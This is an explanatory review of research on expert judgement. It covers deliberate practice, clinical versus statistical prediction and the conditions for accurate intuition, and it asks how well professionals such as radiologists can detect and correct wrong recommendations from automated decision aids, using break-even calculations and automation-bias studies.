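Starting intensive practice early may not be the best way to reach the top. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed research on 34,839 world-class adults in science, music, sport and chess. They found that exceptional young performers and world-class adults were largely different people. The young performers had usually improved fast by concentrating on one discipline, such as a single sport, while the world-class adults had more often improved gradually and practised several.

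Earlier research mostly studied young people and adults below the highest level, and found that more practice in a discipline predicted better performance. Güllich and colleagues show that this pattern does not simply continue to the very top. But they don't show that practising other disciplines causes later success, because nobody assigned children to specialise or to try several disciplines.

Selection could produce some of the pattern. Suppose two 15-year-olds play tennis equally well, but one has practised it intensively since the age of five and the other has split her time between tennis, football and swimming. The second has reached the same level with less tennis practice, so she may have more talent or better coaching. If she later overtakes the first, that may be the reason, rather than the football and swimming.

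### Why the figure for professions is so low

Professions are the field in the 2014 analysis most relevant to choosing people to check machine advice, but they also have the weakest evidence. It consists of seven results for computer programmers, military pilots, soccer referees and insurance sellers. The average correlation between practice and performance was 0.05, and the published significance test implies that it could plausibly be as high as about 0.25. Even then, practice would explain only about 6% of the variance, so the small number of participants can't fully explain the weak correlation.

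Poor measurement probably matters more. The researchers who studied the soccer referees said that most of the practice they counted was not relevant to making accurate calls. None of the results for professions met Ericsson and Harwell's three conditions. Macnamara and colleagues suggest that deliberate practice may be less well defined in professions than in music or chess, and that people may start a job with different amounts of knowledge and so need different amounts of practice to do it well. Performance is also hard to measure. An insurance seller's results, for example, depend partly on the customers.

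Routine work may also include very little deliberate practice to measure. Ericsson (2006) argues that people who do routine work proficiently may not improve any further. A radiologist, for example, reads the next scan because a patient needs a diagnosis, whether or not it helps her work on a weakness, and she may never learn whether she was right.

Experienced workers may still have room to improve, despite the low figure. Ericsson and colleagues describe typesetters with about ten years' experience who improved their performance by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks after their employer introduced a bonus. They may have worked harder, but their gradual improvement suggests that they were also learning.

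Practice might still be less useful in some kinds of professional work. Macnamara and colleagues found that it explained 24% of the variance in performance for highly predictable activities such as running, 12% for moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% for unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. A pilot can rehearse an engine failure many times and then face one that develops differently.

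The studies of professions can't separate these explanations, because they hardly measured deliberate practice. They are weak evidence that it fails to help professionals, and they don't support relying on years in the job instead. In a better test, some radiologists would practise on old scans with known diagnoses, learning the right answer after each one, while others carried on with their usual work. Both groups would then read a new set of scans, and the difference in their accuracy would show how much the practice had helped.

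## When does long experience fail to make judgement accurate?

Experienced people in many occupations trust their own judgement, but it is accurate in only some of those occupations. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) compared findings from different fields. In summarising that review, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) lists livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, grain inspectors and insurance analysts among those who did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Larrick and Feiler describe early studies in which clinical psychologists, despite years of training, diagnosed patients no better than psychology students did.

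Two groups of researchers had reached opposite conclusions about expertise, and Shanteau thought this was because they had studied experts in different fields. Psychologists who studied decisions had mostly tested people who judge human behaviour, and found many errors. Cognitive scientists had mostly tested people such as physicists, and found them better than novices at almost everything.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

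In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published the best-known challenge to experienced judgement, a comparison of two ways of turning information about a person into a prediction. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines one, the clinical method, as informal thought, sometimes with discussion among colleagues. The other, the statistical or mechanical method, applies a fixed procedure, such as an equation. A parole board using a formula might add points for each earlier conviction, subtract some for a steady job, and predict a new offence if the total is high enough.

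Meehl found about 20 studies that had compared clinicians' predictions with those from formulas, on outcomes such as academic success, reoffending and violence. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every study.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and behaviour that compared clinicians with formulas. Formulas did better in 63 studies, clinicians in eight, and the other 65 showed no real difference. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate. Some of their largest advantages were in predicting college grades, job turnover and suicide attempts, and in diagnosing throat infections.

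In nearly half the studies, formulas and people were about equally accurate, so a formula often brings no gain in accuracy, although it may still be cheaper. The studies also tested only how people combine information, which is a different skill from collecting it. For example, a formula can include ratings of a patient, but an interviewer still has to make them.

Clinicians are less accurate than formulas partly because they are inconsistent. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. He then built a formula for each clinician from the weight they seemed to give each scale. The formulas almost always diagnosed new patients more accurately than the clinicians they were based on.

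A formula that imitates a clinician's ratings can be more accurate than the clinician because it keeps her consistent rule and drops the random variation in how she applies it. Suppose her ratings consist only of the rule plus random variation unrelated to the patient. If the random part makes up 36% of the variance in the ratings, their correlation with the truth is √0.64, or 0.8, times that of the rule alone. A rule with a correlation of 0.50 would then produce ratings with a correlation of 0.40. The formula would do worse than the clinician if her departures from the rule reflected enough real knowledge about particular patients, but Goldberg's results give little sign of that.

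### Doctors' years in practice

Meehl's comparisons don't show whether people get better with experience, since a clinician could improve for decades and still be less accurate than a formula. In *Systematic Review*, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) found 62 sets of results relating doctors' knowledge or quality of care to their age or years in practice.

| With more years in practice, performance was | Sets of results |
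|---|---|
| Worse on every measure | 32 |
| Worse on some measures, no different on others | 13 |
| Better at first, then worse | 2 |
| No different | 13 |
| Better on some measures, no different on others | 1 |
| Better on every measure | 1 |

All 12 studies of medical knowledge found that doctors with longer careers knew less. In one of them, doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in heart-attack treatments that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in treatments that trials had discredited.

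The strongest study of patients' health covered 39,007 people with heart attacks and 4,546 doctors. Mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor graduated, after the researchers accounted for the patients' risk of death, the doctors' specialties and the number of patients they saw. This estimate is a little less than twice its standard error, so on its own it is only moderate evidence.

The review gave small surveys and large studies equal weight, and journals may have been less likely to publish studies that found no link. It also compared older doctors with younger ones, so it can't show that any individual doctor got worse. The older doctors had trained before evidence-based medicine became common, and Choudhry and colleagues suggest that younger doctors may keep up better as they age.

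Much of the research measured whether doctors knew and followed current standards, which favours those who learned them recently. Long experience might still help with complex cases or difficult diagnoses, but researchers had not rigorously tested this. In one study of 278 psychiatrists, however, the odds of correctly diagnosing depression fell by about 41% for each additional ten years of age or practice.

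Doctors may not discover through ordinary work that their knowledge is out of date. In an invented example, 10% of patients die with an old treatment and 8% with a new one. A doctor who treats 50 patients a year would expect five deaths with the old treatment and four with the new one, but chance often changes the number by more than one. A trial with thousands of patients can detect the difference, but the doctor has to read about the result.

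### Tasks that suit experts

In Shanteau's theory, competence requires knowledge of the field, certain psychological traits, the ability to make hard decisions, good strategies and a suitable task. He thought researchers had paid too little attention to the task, and identified features of tasks that separate fields with good experts from fields with poor ones. The table lists most of them.

| Experts tend to do well if | Experts tend to do badly if |
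|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
| Problems are fairly predictable | Problems are less predictable |
| Tasks repeat | Each task is unique |
| They get feedback | They get no feedback |
| They can analyse the problem objectively | They have only subjective analysis |
| They can divide the problem into parts | They have to judge it as a whole |
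| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

A grain inspector judges one sample after another, and inspecting the grain doesn't change it. An intelligence analyst, by contrast, may have to predict what a foreign leader will do in an unprecedented crisis.

These features tend to occur together, so comparing occupations can't easily separate their effects. Some may also be results of expertise, since people can build decision aids only after they understand a problem fairly well. The list also has exceptions, such as test pilots, who did well although an aircraft in flight is constantly changing. The general approach has lasted, however. Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, also use features of tasks to explain why experts in some fields are more skilled than those in others.

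### Kahneman and Klein's two conditions

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began their joint work expecting to disagree. Klein worked in naturalistic decision making, a tradition that studies experienced people at work and tends to admire them. In the 1980s, he and two colleagues studied fire commanders. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to choose between two. A commander imagined carrying out the option, changed it if he foresaw a problem, and considered another only if he couldn't fix the first.

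Other researchers in this tradition studied nurses in newborn intensive care units. The nurses could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. By asking about particular babies, the researchers identified a range of warning signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

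Kahneman came from the heuristics and biases tradition, which studies errors in judgement and owes much to Meehl. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this feeling the illusion of validity.

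The two traditions also judged professionals by different standards. Klein's colleagues compared them with the best people in the same job, while Kahneman's preferred to compare them with a formula that made the best use of the available information. An experienced clinician who does better than a novice but worse than the formula can therefore look skilled to one group and poor to the other.

Kahneman and Klein agreed with Herbert Simon that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. A nurse recognises a sick baby much as a chess master recognises a familiar pattern of pieces. Such intuition can be accurate only under two conditions.

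The first condition for accurate judgement is that the environment has high validity, meaning a stable link between observable cues and later outcomes. Poker has high validity even though good players lose many hands, because the best bets still pay off over time. By contrast, Kahneman and Klein treat the future price of a single stock as practically unpredictable, because the current price already reflects any useful public information, and they say the same of long-term political forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied such forecasts for some 15 years and found that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

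The second condition is that people have a chance to learn the cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Deliberate practice can provide that chance, but only where there are valid cues to learn.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected many of them and his predictions seemed accurate. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with misleading feedback "wicked".

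It can be hard to know in advance whether an environment has valid cues. Kahneman and Klein admit that nobody could be sure how Tetlock's study would turn out. If the only evidence that an environment lacks valid cues is that experts fail in it, then blaming their failure on the lack of cues is circular. A formula that predicts well partly solves this problem, because it proves that useful cues exist. A formula's failure is weaker evidence that they don't, since people may be using cues that nobody has recorded, as the nurses were.

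According to Kahneman and Klein, formulas clearly outperform people in two situations. The first is when cues are weak, because a formula is better at finding them and uses them consistently. The second is when cues are so strong that the task is almost perfectly predictable, because people's attention occasionally lapses and they do worse. Personal lending is an example of the first, since few borrowers default and it is hard to predict which ones will. Lenders have largely replaced loan officers' judgement with formulas, and Kahneman and Klein consider the resulting decisions fairer, faster and cheaper.

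### Confidence and the edges of a skill

Experts can be confident without being accurate. Larrick and Feiler report that when people say they are 90% sure of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time.

Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well information fits together, whatever its quality. A manager might feel sure about a job applicant because three of the applicant's former colleagues praise him, without knowing that they are repeating one person's opinion. A skilled intuition and a lucky guess can also feel the same, because people don't usually know where their intuitions come from.

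Experts can be especially overconfident when a task lies just outside their skill. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they did well at some of their work and badly at the rest. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule in most professions. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A financial analyst who can tell whether a company will sell its products may wrongly assume that she can also tell whether its shares are underpriced. Her successes with the first question give her confidence about the second, where feedback is slow and unclear.

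People in some occupations seem to know their limits better. Weather forecasters and engineers typically resist requests for judgements outside their field, which Kahneman and Klein attribute to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Klein also stresses that real experts can recognise when a case fits no familiar pattern. Some doctors notice that a patient's symptoms don't fit a pattern they know, and deliberately search for the diagnosis. Kahneman is more doubtful. In an interview with both men published by McKinsey, he said that experts don't know exactly where their expertise ends, and that he trusted intuition less than Klein did when a problem was nearly unique.

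Their disagreement matters for checking automated advice because people who recognize an unusual case can examine the advice more closely, while people who feel equally sure about every case have no reason to. The two authors describe examples of both kinds of people but don't measure how common each is.

### Three occupations

Weather forecasters meet both conditions for much of their work. Today's pressure and wind are valid cues to tomorrow's temperature, and by tomorrow evening the forecaster knows how far off she was. She can practise this hundreds of times a year. Forecasters are less successful with hail, which is much rarer and so gives them less practice.

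Stock pickers get even faster feedback, since prices change all day, but they lack valid cues to learn from. Someone who buys 20 stocks will see some of them rise, and may remember good reasons for having chosen those. If thousands of people pick stocks at random, a few will beat the market for years and look like experts. More experience gives stock pickers more successes to explain, but it doesn't make their judgement more accurate.

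Radiologists have valid cues, or they couldn't detect most abnormalities in a fifth of a second, but their feedback is uneven. If a radiologist reports a possible tumour, a biopsy may soon show whether she was right, but if she reports a normal scan, she may hear nothing more, even if the patient is diagnosed elsewhere two years later. She can therefore learn a good deal about her false alarms but little about the tumours she misses. After years of work, she may be confident about normal scans mainly because nobody has told her which ones she got wrong.

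### The broken leg

If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, then 80% is the best estimate for a particular boy in that group when nothing else is known about him. Some critics of statistical prediction deny that group figures apply to individuals, and the psychologist Gordon Allport used this example in the 1940s to argue that the boy's own chance could be different. The stronger argument for human judgement is that people sometimes have relevant information about the individual that the group figure leaves out.

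Meehl himself gave the classic example of when to override a formula. A formula based on facts such as age and academic field gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now set the formula aside, because such accidents are too rare for it to include and a broken leg obviously makes the trip unlikely.

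The same argument applies to changes that affect many people at once. Suppose a bank fitted its lending formula to data from years when a town's main factory was open. A loan officer who hears that the factory will close next month knows something important about hundreds of applicants that the formula will not include until some of them stop paying. Kahneman and Klein both accept that formulas often beat people, but they still want people to supervise the formulas and watch for such changes.

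Meehl and other defenders of formulas object that people find exceptions like the broken leg far too often. A fact has to be very informative to justify overruling a good formula. A formula that is right 90% of the time has nine successes for every failure, so overruling it is more likely to be right than wrong only if the new fact is more than nine times as common among the failures as among the successes. A broken leg easily passes this test. But suppose the professor looked tired at lunch, and he looks tired three times as often on days when the formula wrongly predicts he will go out as on days when it correctly predicts it. The odds that he will go fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so the formula's prediction still has a 75% chance of being right.

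Overruling the software correctly a few times can't make up for overruling it wrongly many times. The hypothetical radiologist caught eight of the software's ten errors but still did worse than his colleague who accepted everything, because he also overruled it many times when it was right.

Each reason for overriding a formula may seem convincing, since any case looks unusual to someone who knows enough about it. A broken leg is a good reason to override a prediction that someone will go to the cinema, because the injury and its effect are both obvious and nobody needs a trained intuition to use them. A parole officer who overrides a formula because a prisoner seemed sincere is relying on an impression, and he may never have had a chance to learn how such impressions relate to reoffending.

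## What must a person be able to do to catch a wrong recommendation?

Most wrong recommendations are harder to recognise than a prediction that someone with a broken leg will go to the cinema. A radiologist who sees "nothing found" beside a scan can check it by reading the scan herself and comparing her conclusion with the software's, or by inspecting the recommendation and any reasons given for it.

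### Solving the problem or inspecting the answer

A person who checks a recommendation by solving the problem themselves must be able to do the task unaided, at least on the cases the machine gets wrong. If their answer differs from the machine's, they must also be able to judge whether the machine's is wrong, because the disagreement shows only that at least one answer is. Inspecting the recommendation can require much less skill, since a person who could never have found the answer may still know enough to see that it is right or that it contains a mistake.

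*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses a maze as an example. If software reports that a path to the exit exists, a person can check this only by searching the maze. If the software also draws the path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. She only needs to know what counts as a valid path.

Checking the drawn path can confirm that an exit is reachable, but if the path crosses a wall, another path may still exist. Claims that an option is the best are also hard to check, because a path to one of three exits doesn't show that this exit is the nearest. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to every exit would help, although the person would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

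Radiology has a similar asymmetry. A mark labelled "tumour suspected" gives the radiologist one place to examine. To check "nothing found", she has to search the whole scan, much as she would without the software.

The reasons given for a recommendation help a person catch a mistake only if they bear on whether the recommendation is right. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, software wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's early praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. Someone who checks only the highlighted words will accept the wrong classification.

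Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from experiments in which people saw a machine's advice with an explanation. In the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, people and machine together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the five tasks, such as mazes and factual questions, also differ in other ways from tasks like predicting crime.

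### The break-even rule

Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the person turns into right ones, and *f* the share of its right answers that the person turns into wrong ones. Final accuracy is then

a + (1 − a)c − af.

The person adds accuracy only if the second term is larger than the third:

(1 − a)c > af.

Suppose the machine is right in 75 of 100 cases. A person who changes 10% of those right answers to wrong ones loses 7.5 of them, so she must correct more than 7.5 of the 25 wrong answers, or 30%, to be more accurate than the machine alone. When the machine's accuracy *a* is 0.75, *c* must exceed 3*f*, where *c* is the share of wrong answers she corrects and *f* is the share of right answers she changes to wrong ones.

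When *a* is 0.95, *c* must exceed 19*f*. A person who spoils 2% of the right answers has to correct more than 38% of the wrong ones to improve on the machine. If she spoils more than about 5.3%, she will do worse than the machine even if she corrects all its errors. The radiologist who caught eight of his software's ten errors couldn't break even either. The software's accuracy was 0.90 and his *f* was 13%, so he would have needed a *c* of 120%.

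The rule compares a checker with someone who accepts every recommendation. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains why this comparison matters. In many studies, people did better with machine advice than without it, but the machine was more accurate than they were. They could have improved by always following it, so the improvement doesn't show that they caught any errors. A person who is more accurate than the machine must also do better with its advice than she would alone.

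When there are more than two possible answers, a person who notices an error must still find the right answer. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with a machine that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when it is wrong, and they then solve the problem themselves. Avery is right 80% of the time alone (*c* = 0.8) and Blake 50% (*c* = 0.5), so their final accuracy is 82% and 55%.

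### When some errors cost more

A missed tumour usually matters more than an unnecessary follow-up. If *G* is the benefit of correcting a wrong answer and *L* is the loss from spoiling a right one, the person adds value only if

(1 − a)cG > afL.

*G* and *L* can depend on what the machine recommended. Suppose 99% of the software's "nothing found" results are right. If a missed tumour and an unnecessary follow-up were equally bad, a radiologist who overrides these results would need a *c* of more than 99*f*. If a missed tumour is 20 times as bad, *c* has to exceed only about 5*f*.

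Now suppose only half of the software's "tumour suspected" results are right. If both kinds of error were equally harmful, she would need *c* to exceed *f*. But dismissing one real tumour does as much harm as correctly dismissing 20 false alarms does good, so *c* must exceed 20*f*. It would therefore be a mistake for a radiologist to be equally ready to override both kinds of result.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the corresponding rule for a single case. In the notation used here, a person should override when the evidence she sees is more than

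(a / (1 − a)) × (L / G)

times as likely if the machine is wrong as if it is right. This is the test that the broken leg passed and the tired professor failed. The ratio of *c* to *f* measures the average strength of the evidence behind a person's overrides. She can therefore break even on average and still lose accuracy through her weakest ones.

### Discrimination and willingness to accept

If software chooses between two answers and is right on 75 of 100 cases, a person who overrides it ten times will get between 65 and 85 right, depending on which ten she overrides. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that how often people accept advice doesn't determine how accurate they will be.

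Signal detection theory separates two reasons for a checker's results. One is discrimination, or how well she tells right advice from wrong. The other is her criterion, which is how much evidence of an error she demands before she overrides. In a task with two answers, discrimination is

d′ = z(c) − z(f),

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A person who decides to be more suspicious raises both *c* and *f*. To raise *c* without raising *f*, she has to discriminate better.

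The table gives calculated results for checkers with different levels of discrimination and different criteria.

| d′ | Right answers spoiled (f) | Wrong answers corrected (c) | Final accuracy if machine is 75% right | Final accuracy if machine is 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 76.6% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 26% | 77.7% | 91.5% |
| 1 | 31% | 69% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 37% | 83.6% | 95.9% |
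| 2 | 5% | 64% | 87.2% | 93.4% |

A checker with a d′ of 1 can raise the weaker machine's accuracy if she overrides it sparingly. She lowers the stronger machine's accuracy in all three rows, and even with the best possible criterion, she would add only about one right answer in 10,000 cases.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people could tell right advice from wrong in ten datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, from dermatologists to online workers. When people disagreed with the machine, they adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong, which gives a d′, the standard measure of discrimination, of only about 0.4.

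These people were also too reluctant to change their minds. The machine was right in about 62% of the disagreements, but the figures imply that people finished with the right answer in only about 52%, so they would have done better to accept the machine's answer every time. These rates are approximate because, for four of the datasets, the researchers estimated how often people changed their minds by comparing separate groups with and without advice.

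People can also become more willing to accept advice without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from a system that analysed both photographs and specifications. Some participants could see what the system had concluded from each source. They followed the advice more often when the two conclusions agreed, although the researchers had arranged for it to be right 75% of the time whether the conclusions agreed or not. Relying on agreement was reasonable, since it is often a good sign outside the laboratory, but it didn't help anyone find the errors.

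According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), two ways of presenting advice can lead to equal performance while changing how much evidence people demand, so measuring accuracy alone can miss the change.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a way to measure the two problems separately. They compare a person with two ideal decision-makers who have the same information. The first makes the best use of it, and the second makes the best use of it while following the machine only as often as the person does.

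Suppose a person and a machine disagree on 20 cases, and the machine is right on 12. The person follows the machine six times, correctly in four, and finishes with ten right answers. If the available information settled every case, an ideal decision-maker would get all 20 right. An ideal decision-maker who could follow the machine only six times would get 14. The person loses six answers by following the machine too rarely and four by following it on the wrong cases. Telling the person to trust the machine more might recover some of the six, but it wouldn't teach them which cases to trust it on.

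### Skill on the cases the machine gets wrong

Two people with the same overall accuracy can differ greatly in how many of a machine's errors they can correct. Suppose a machine is right on 75 of 100 cases, and two people are each right on 80 when they work alone. The first person is right on 70 of the 75 cases the machine gets right and 10 of the 25 it gets wrong. The second is right on 60 and 20. If each person always knew whose answer to trust when they disagreed with the machine, the first would finish with 85 right answers and the second with 95.

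The second person's advantage depends on that knowledge. If both people always kept their own answers, both would get 80 right. The second person is also wrong in 15 cases where the machine is right, compared with five for the first person, so she has more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

When the machine is very accurate, a person's overall accuracy is an even poorer guide to whether she can catch its errors. If the machine is right on 95 of 100 cases, a person who gets the same five wrong also scores 95 but cannot correct any of its errors.

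Agreement between a person and software is also less reassuring when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose a radiologist and her software are each right on 90 of 100 scans. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82 scans and are right on about 99% of those. If she misreads eight of the ten scans that the software misreads, they agree on 96 and are right on about 92% of those, which is little better than the software's 90% alone. This could easily happen if the software learned from radiologists' past reports, since it may have learned to repeat their mistakes.

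Berger and colleagues found signs that the cases the machine got wrong were also harder for people. When one person working without advice was right and the machine was wrong, a second unaided person was right only 47% of the time. When the first person was wrong and the machine was right, the second person was right 71% of the time.

A person's judgements usually overlap only partly with a program's. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, compared 145 people with five image-recognition programs on 4,800 distorted photographs. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between the judgements of a person and a program, compared with about 0.7 between two people. Combining a person's answers with those of a somewhat less accurate program could therefore work better than combining two people's answers. But the less accurate the weaker of the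 two was, the lower the correlation had to be for the combination to help. The programs date from the 2010s, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

In that study, a statistical model combined the answers. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) also combined answers with a formula in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. Neuroscientists and language models had to tell the real summary of a study from one with altered results. The neuroscientists were slightly less accurate than the models, but adding a neuroscientist's answer improved every combination of models when the formula gave more weight to confident answers. It did not reliably help when the formula ignored confidence.

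A person who checks advice has to do this weighing in her own head. She needs some knowledge that the machine lacks, and she needs to feel more confident when she is right than when she is wrong. Research on overconfidence shows that many experts do poorly on the second requirement.

### Two measures of reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, record people's answers before and after they see a machine's advice, and define two measures:

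- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of those where she was right at first and the advice was wrong.

Suppose software is right on 75 of 100 scans. A radiologist working alone would get 60 of those 75 right, and 10 of the other 25. The advice could therefore correct her on 15 scans and mislead her on 10. If she switches to the software's answer on 10 of the 15, her relative AI reliance is 67%. If she keeps her own answer on 8 of the 10, her relative self-reliance is 80%. She finishes with 60 + 10 + 8 = 78 right answers, three more than the software.

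Her relative self-reliance is 80%, but she catches only eight of the software's 25 errors, so her *c* is 32%. Relative self-reliance leaves out the 15 scans that she and the software both got wrong. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because nobody can tell whether she relied on the software or on herself. This makes sense in a study of how advice affects people, but a tumour that both miss still goes undetected, so *c* includes these cases.

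Researchers don't agree on how to count cases of over-reliance on advice. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, the traditional approach counts any final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had given the same answer before seeing the advice. The review found little research on whether the measures are valid across fields.

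Each measure is also easy to misread on its own. Schemmer and colleagues asked 100 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with simple advice that was right half the time. Relative self-reliance was 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people switched to the machine's answer only 30% of the time when it was right (the relative AI reliance), and 28% of the time when it was wrong. They mostly kept their first answers and hardly distinguished right advice from wrong.

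Fok and Weld object more broadly to judging reliance by results. If a machine is right 99.999% of the time and a person only 60%, an unsure person should follow the machine, even in the rare case where it is wrong. They prefer to judge whether the person followed whichever of the two was more likely to be right. This is fairer to the person, but an organisation still needs to count the errors that get through.

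### Before and after wrong advice

In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) focuses on the cases where the machine is wrong and calculates three figures for them. B⁻ is the share that people get right before they see the advice, CP⁻ is the share they get right afterwards, and Δ⁻ is the change from B⁻ to CP⁻. CP⁻ is the same as *c* in the break-even rule. Liu applied this framework to existing data, including studies of dermatology, chess and a tutorial in logical reasoning.

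The trip-planning study shows most clearly why the first figure matters. Its 258 online participants planned trips under six conditions, which combined three levels of complexity with two kinds of uncertainty. After wrong advice, accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across conditions. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that bad advice does far more harm in some kinds of task than in others.

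However, most of those differences existed before anyone saw the advice. Across the six conditions, people were right on 47.3% of these cases beforehand and 45.7% afterwards, and the two figures were close in each condition. Complexity strongly predicted accuracy after wrong advice, but its effect was not statistically significant once Liu accounted for people's first answers. Participants missed most of the errors mainly because they couldn't solve those problems before seeing the advice.

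Making these participants more suspicious of the machine would probably not have helped much, since a person who rejects a wrong plan still needs a better one. The figures also don't show whether the participants were useful as checkers. If the machine had been right 75% of the time, participants with a *c* of 45.7% would have improved accuracy only if they changed fewer than about 15% of its right answers to wrong ones.

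A small average change doesn't prove that the advice had little effect on individuals, because some people may have improved while others were misled. The participants had also committed to an answer before they saw the machine's. In many workplaces the recommendation is on the screen from the start, and a person who has not yet formed a view has nothing to compare it with.

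## Are experts misled less than novices when the machine is wrong?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. In the experiment, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next for a patient. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the researchers had chosen but presented as the work of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

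| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, they chose the right category about five or six times, while the inexperienced readers did so two or three times. There were only five very experienced readers, but their lead over each of the other groups was roughly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between the two less experienced groups was too small to mean much. Inexperienced readers were also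 the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

Anyone who copied every suggestion from the staged system would have got 70% of the last 40 mammograms right. At the rates in the table, the very experienced readers would have got about 71% right, the moderately experienced 64% and the inexperienced 62%.

The experiment doesn't show why the very experienced readers did better. They may have been better at reading mammograms, or they may have trusted the machine less. All three groups scored about 80% when the suggestion was right, but this doesn't mean they were equally skilled, because right suggestions may have helped the weaker readers most. To tell these explanations apart, researchers also need readings made without advice, and the experiment had none. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns that the figures can't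 be applied directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated.

### Errors that people would have made anyway

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without software. The trial shows how much unaided readings can change the interpretation of aided ones. In 120 readings with a wrong prediction on display, the pathologists reached the right diagnosis only 26 times, or 22%, close to the score of Dratsch's inexperienced readers. In 93 readings, their final diagnosis matched the software's wrong one.

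However, the pathologists' unaided diagnosis had already been wrong in 81 of those 93 readings. They changed from a right answer to a wrong one in only 12. Some of the tasks had two possible answers, such as benign or malignant, so when the unaided diagnosis and the software were both wrong, they necessarily agreed.

The readers in Dratsch's study might not have made most of their errors without the wrong advice. A real system's mistakes often occur on cases that people also find hard, as Berger and colleagues' data suggested. Researchers who plant errors can put them on cases that most readers would otherwise get right, so the wrong advice can turn more correct answers into incorrect ones.

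Unaided readings also matter when comparing professions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians judging cases that an AI got wrong were 63% accurate without its advice and 53% with it. Physicians fell from 64% to 58%, while advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, fell from 68% to 45%. If this difference is real, bad advice misled advanced practice providers more than physicians, even though the two groups were about equally accurate without it. But the estimates are very imprecise. The plausible range for advanced practice providers with advice was 22% to 70%.

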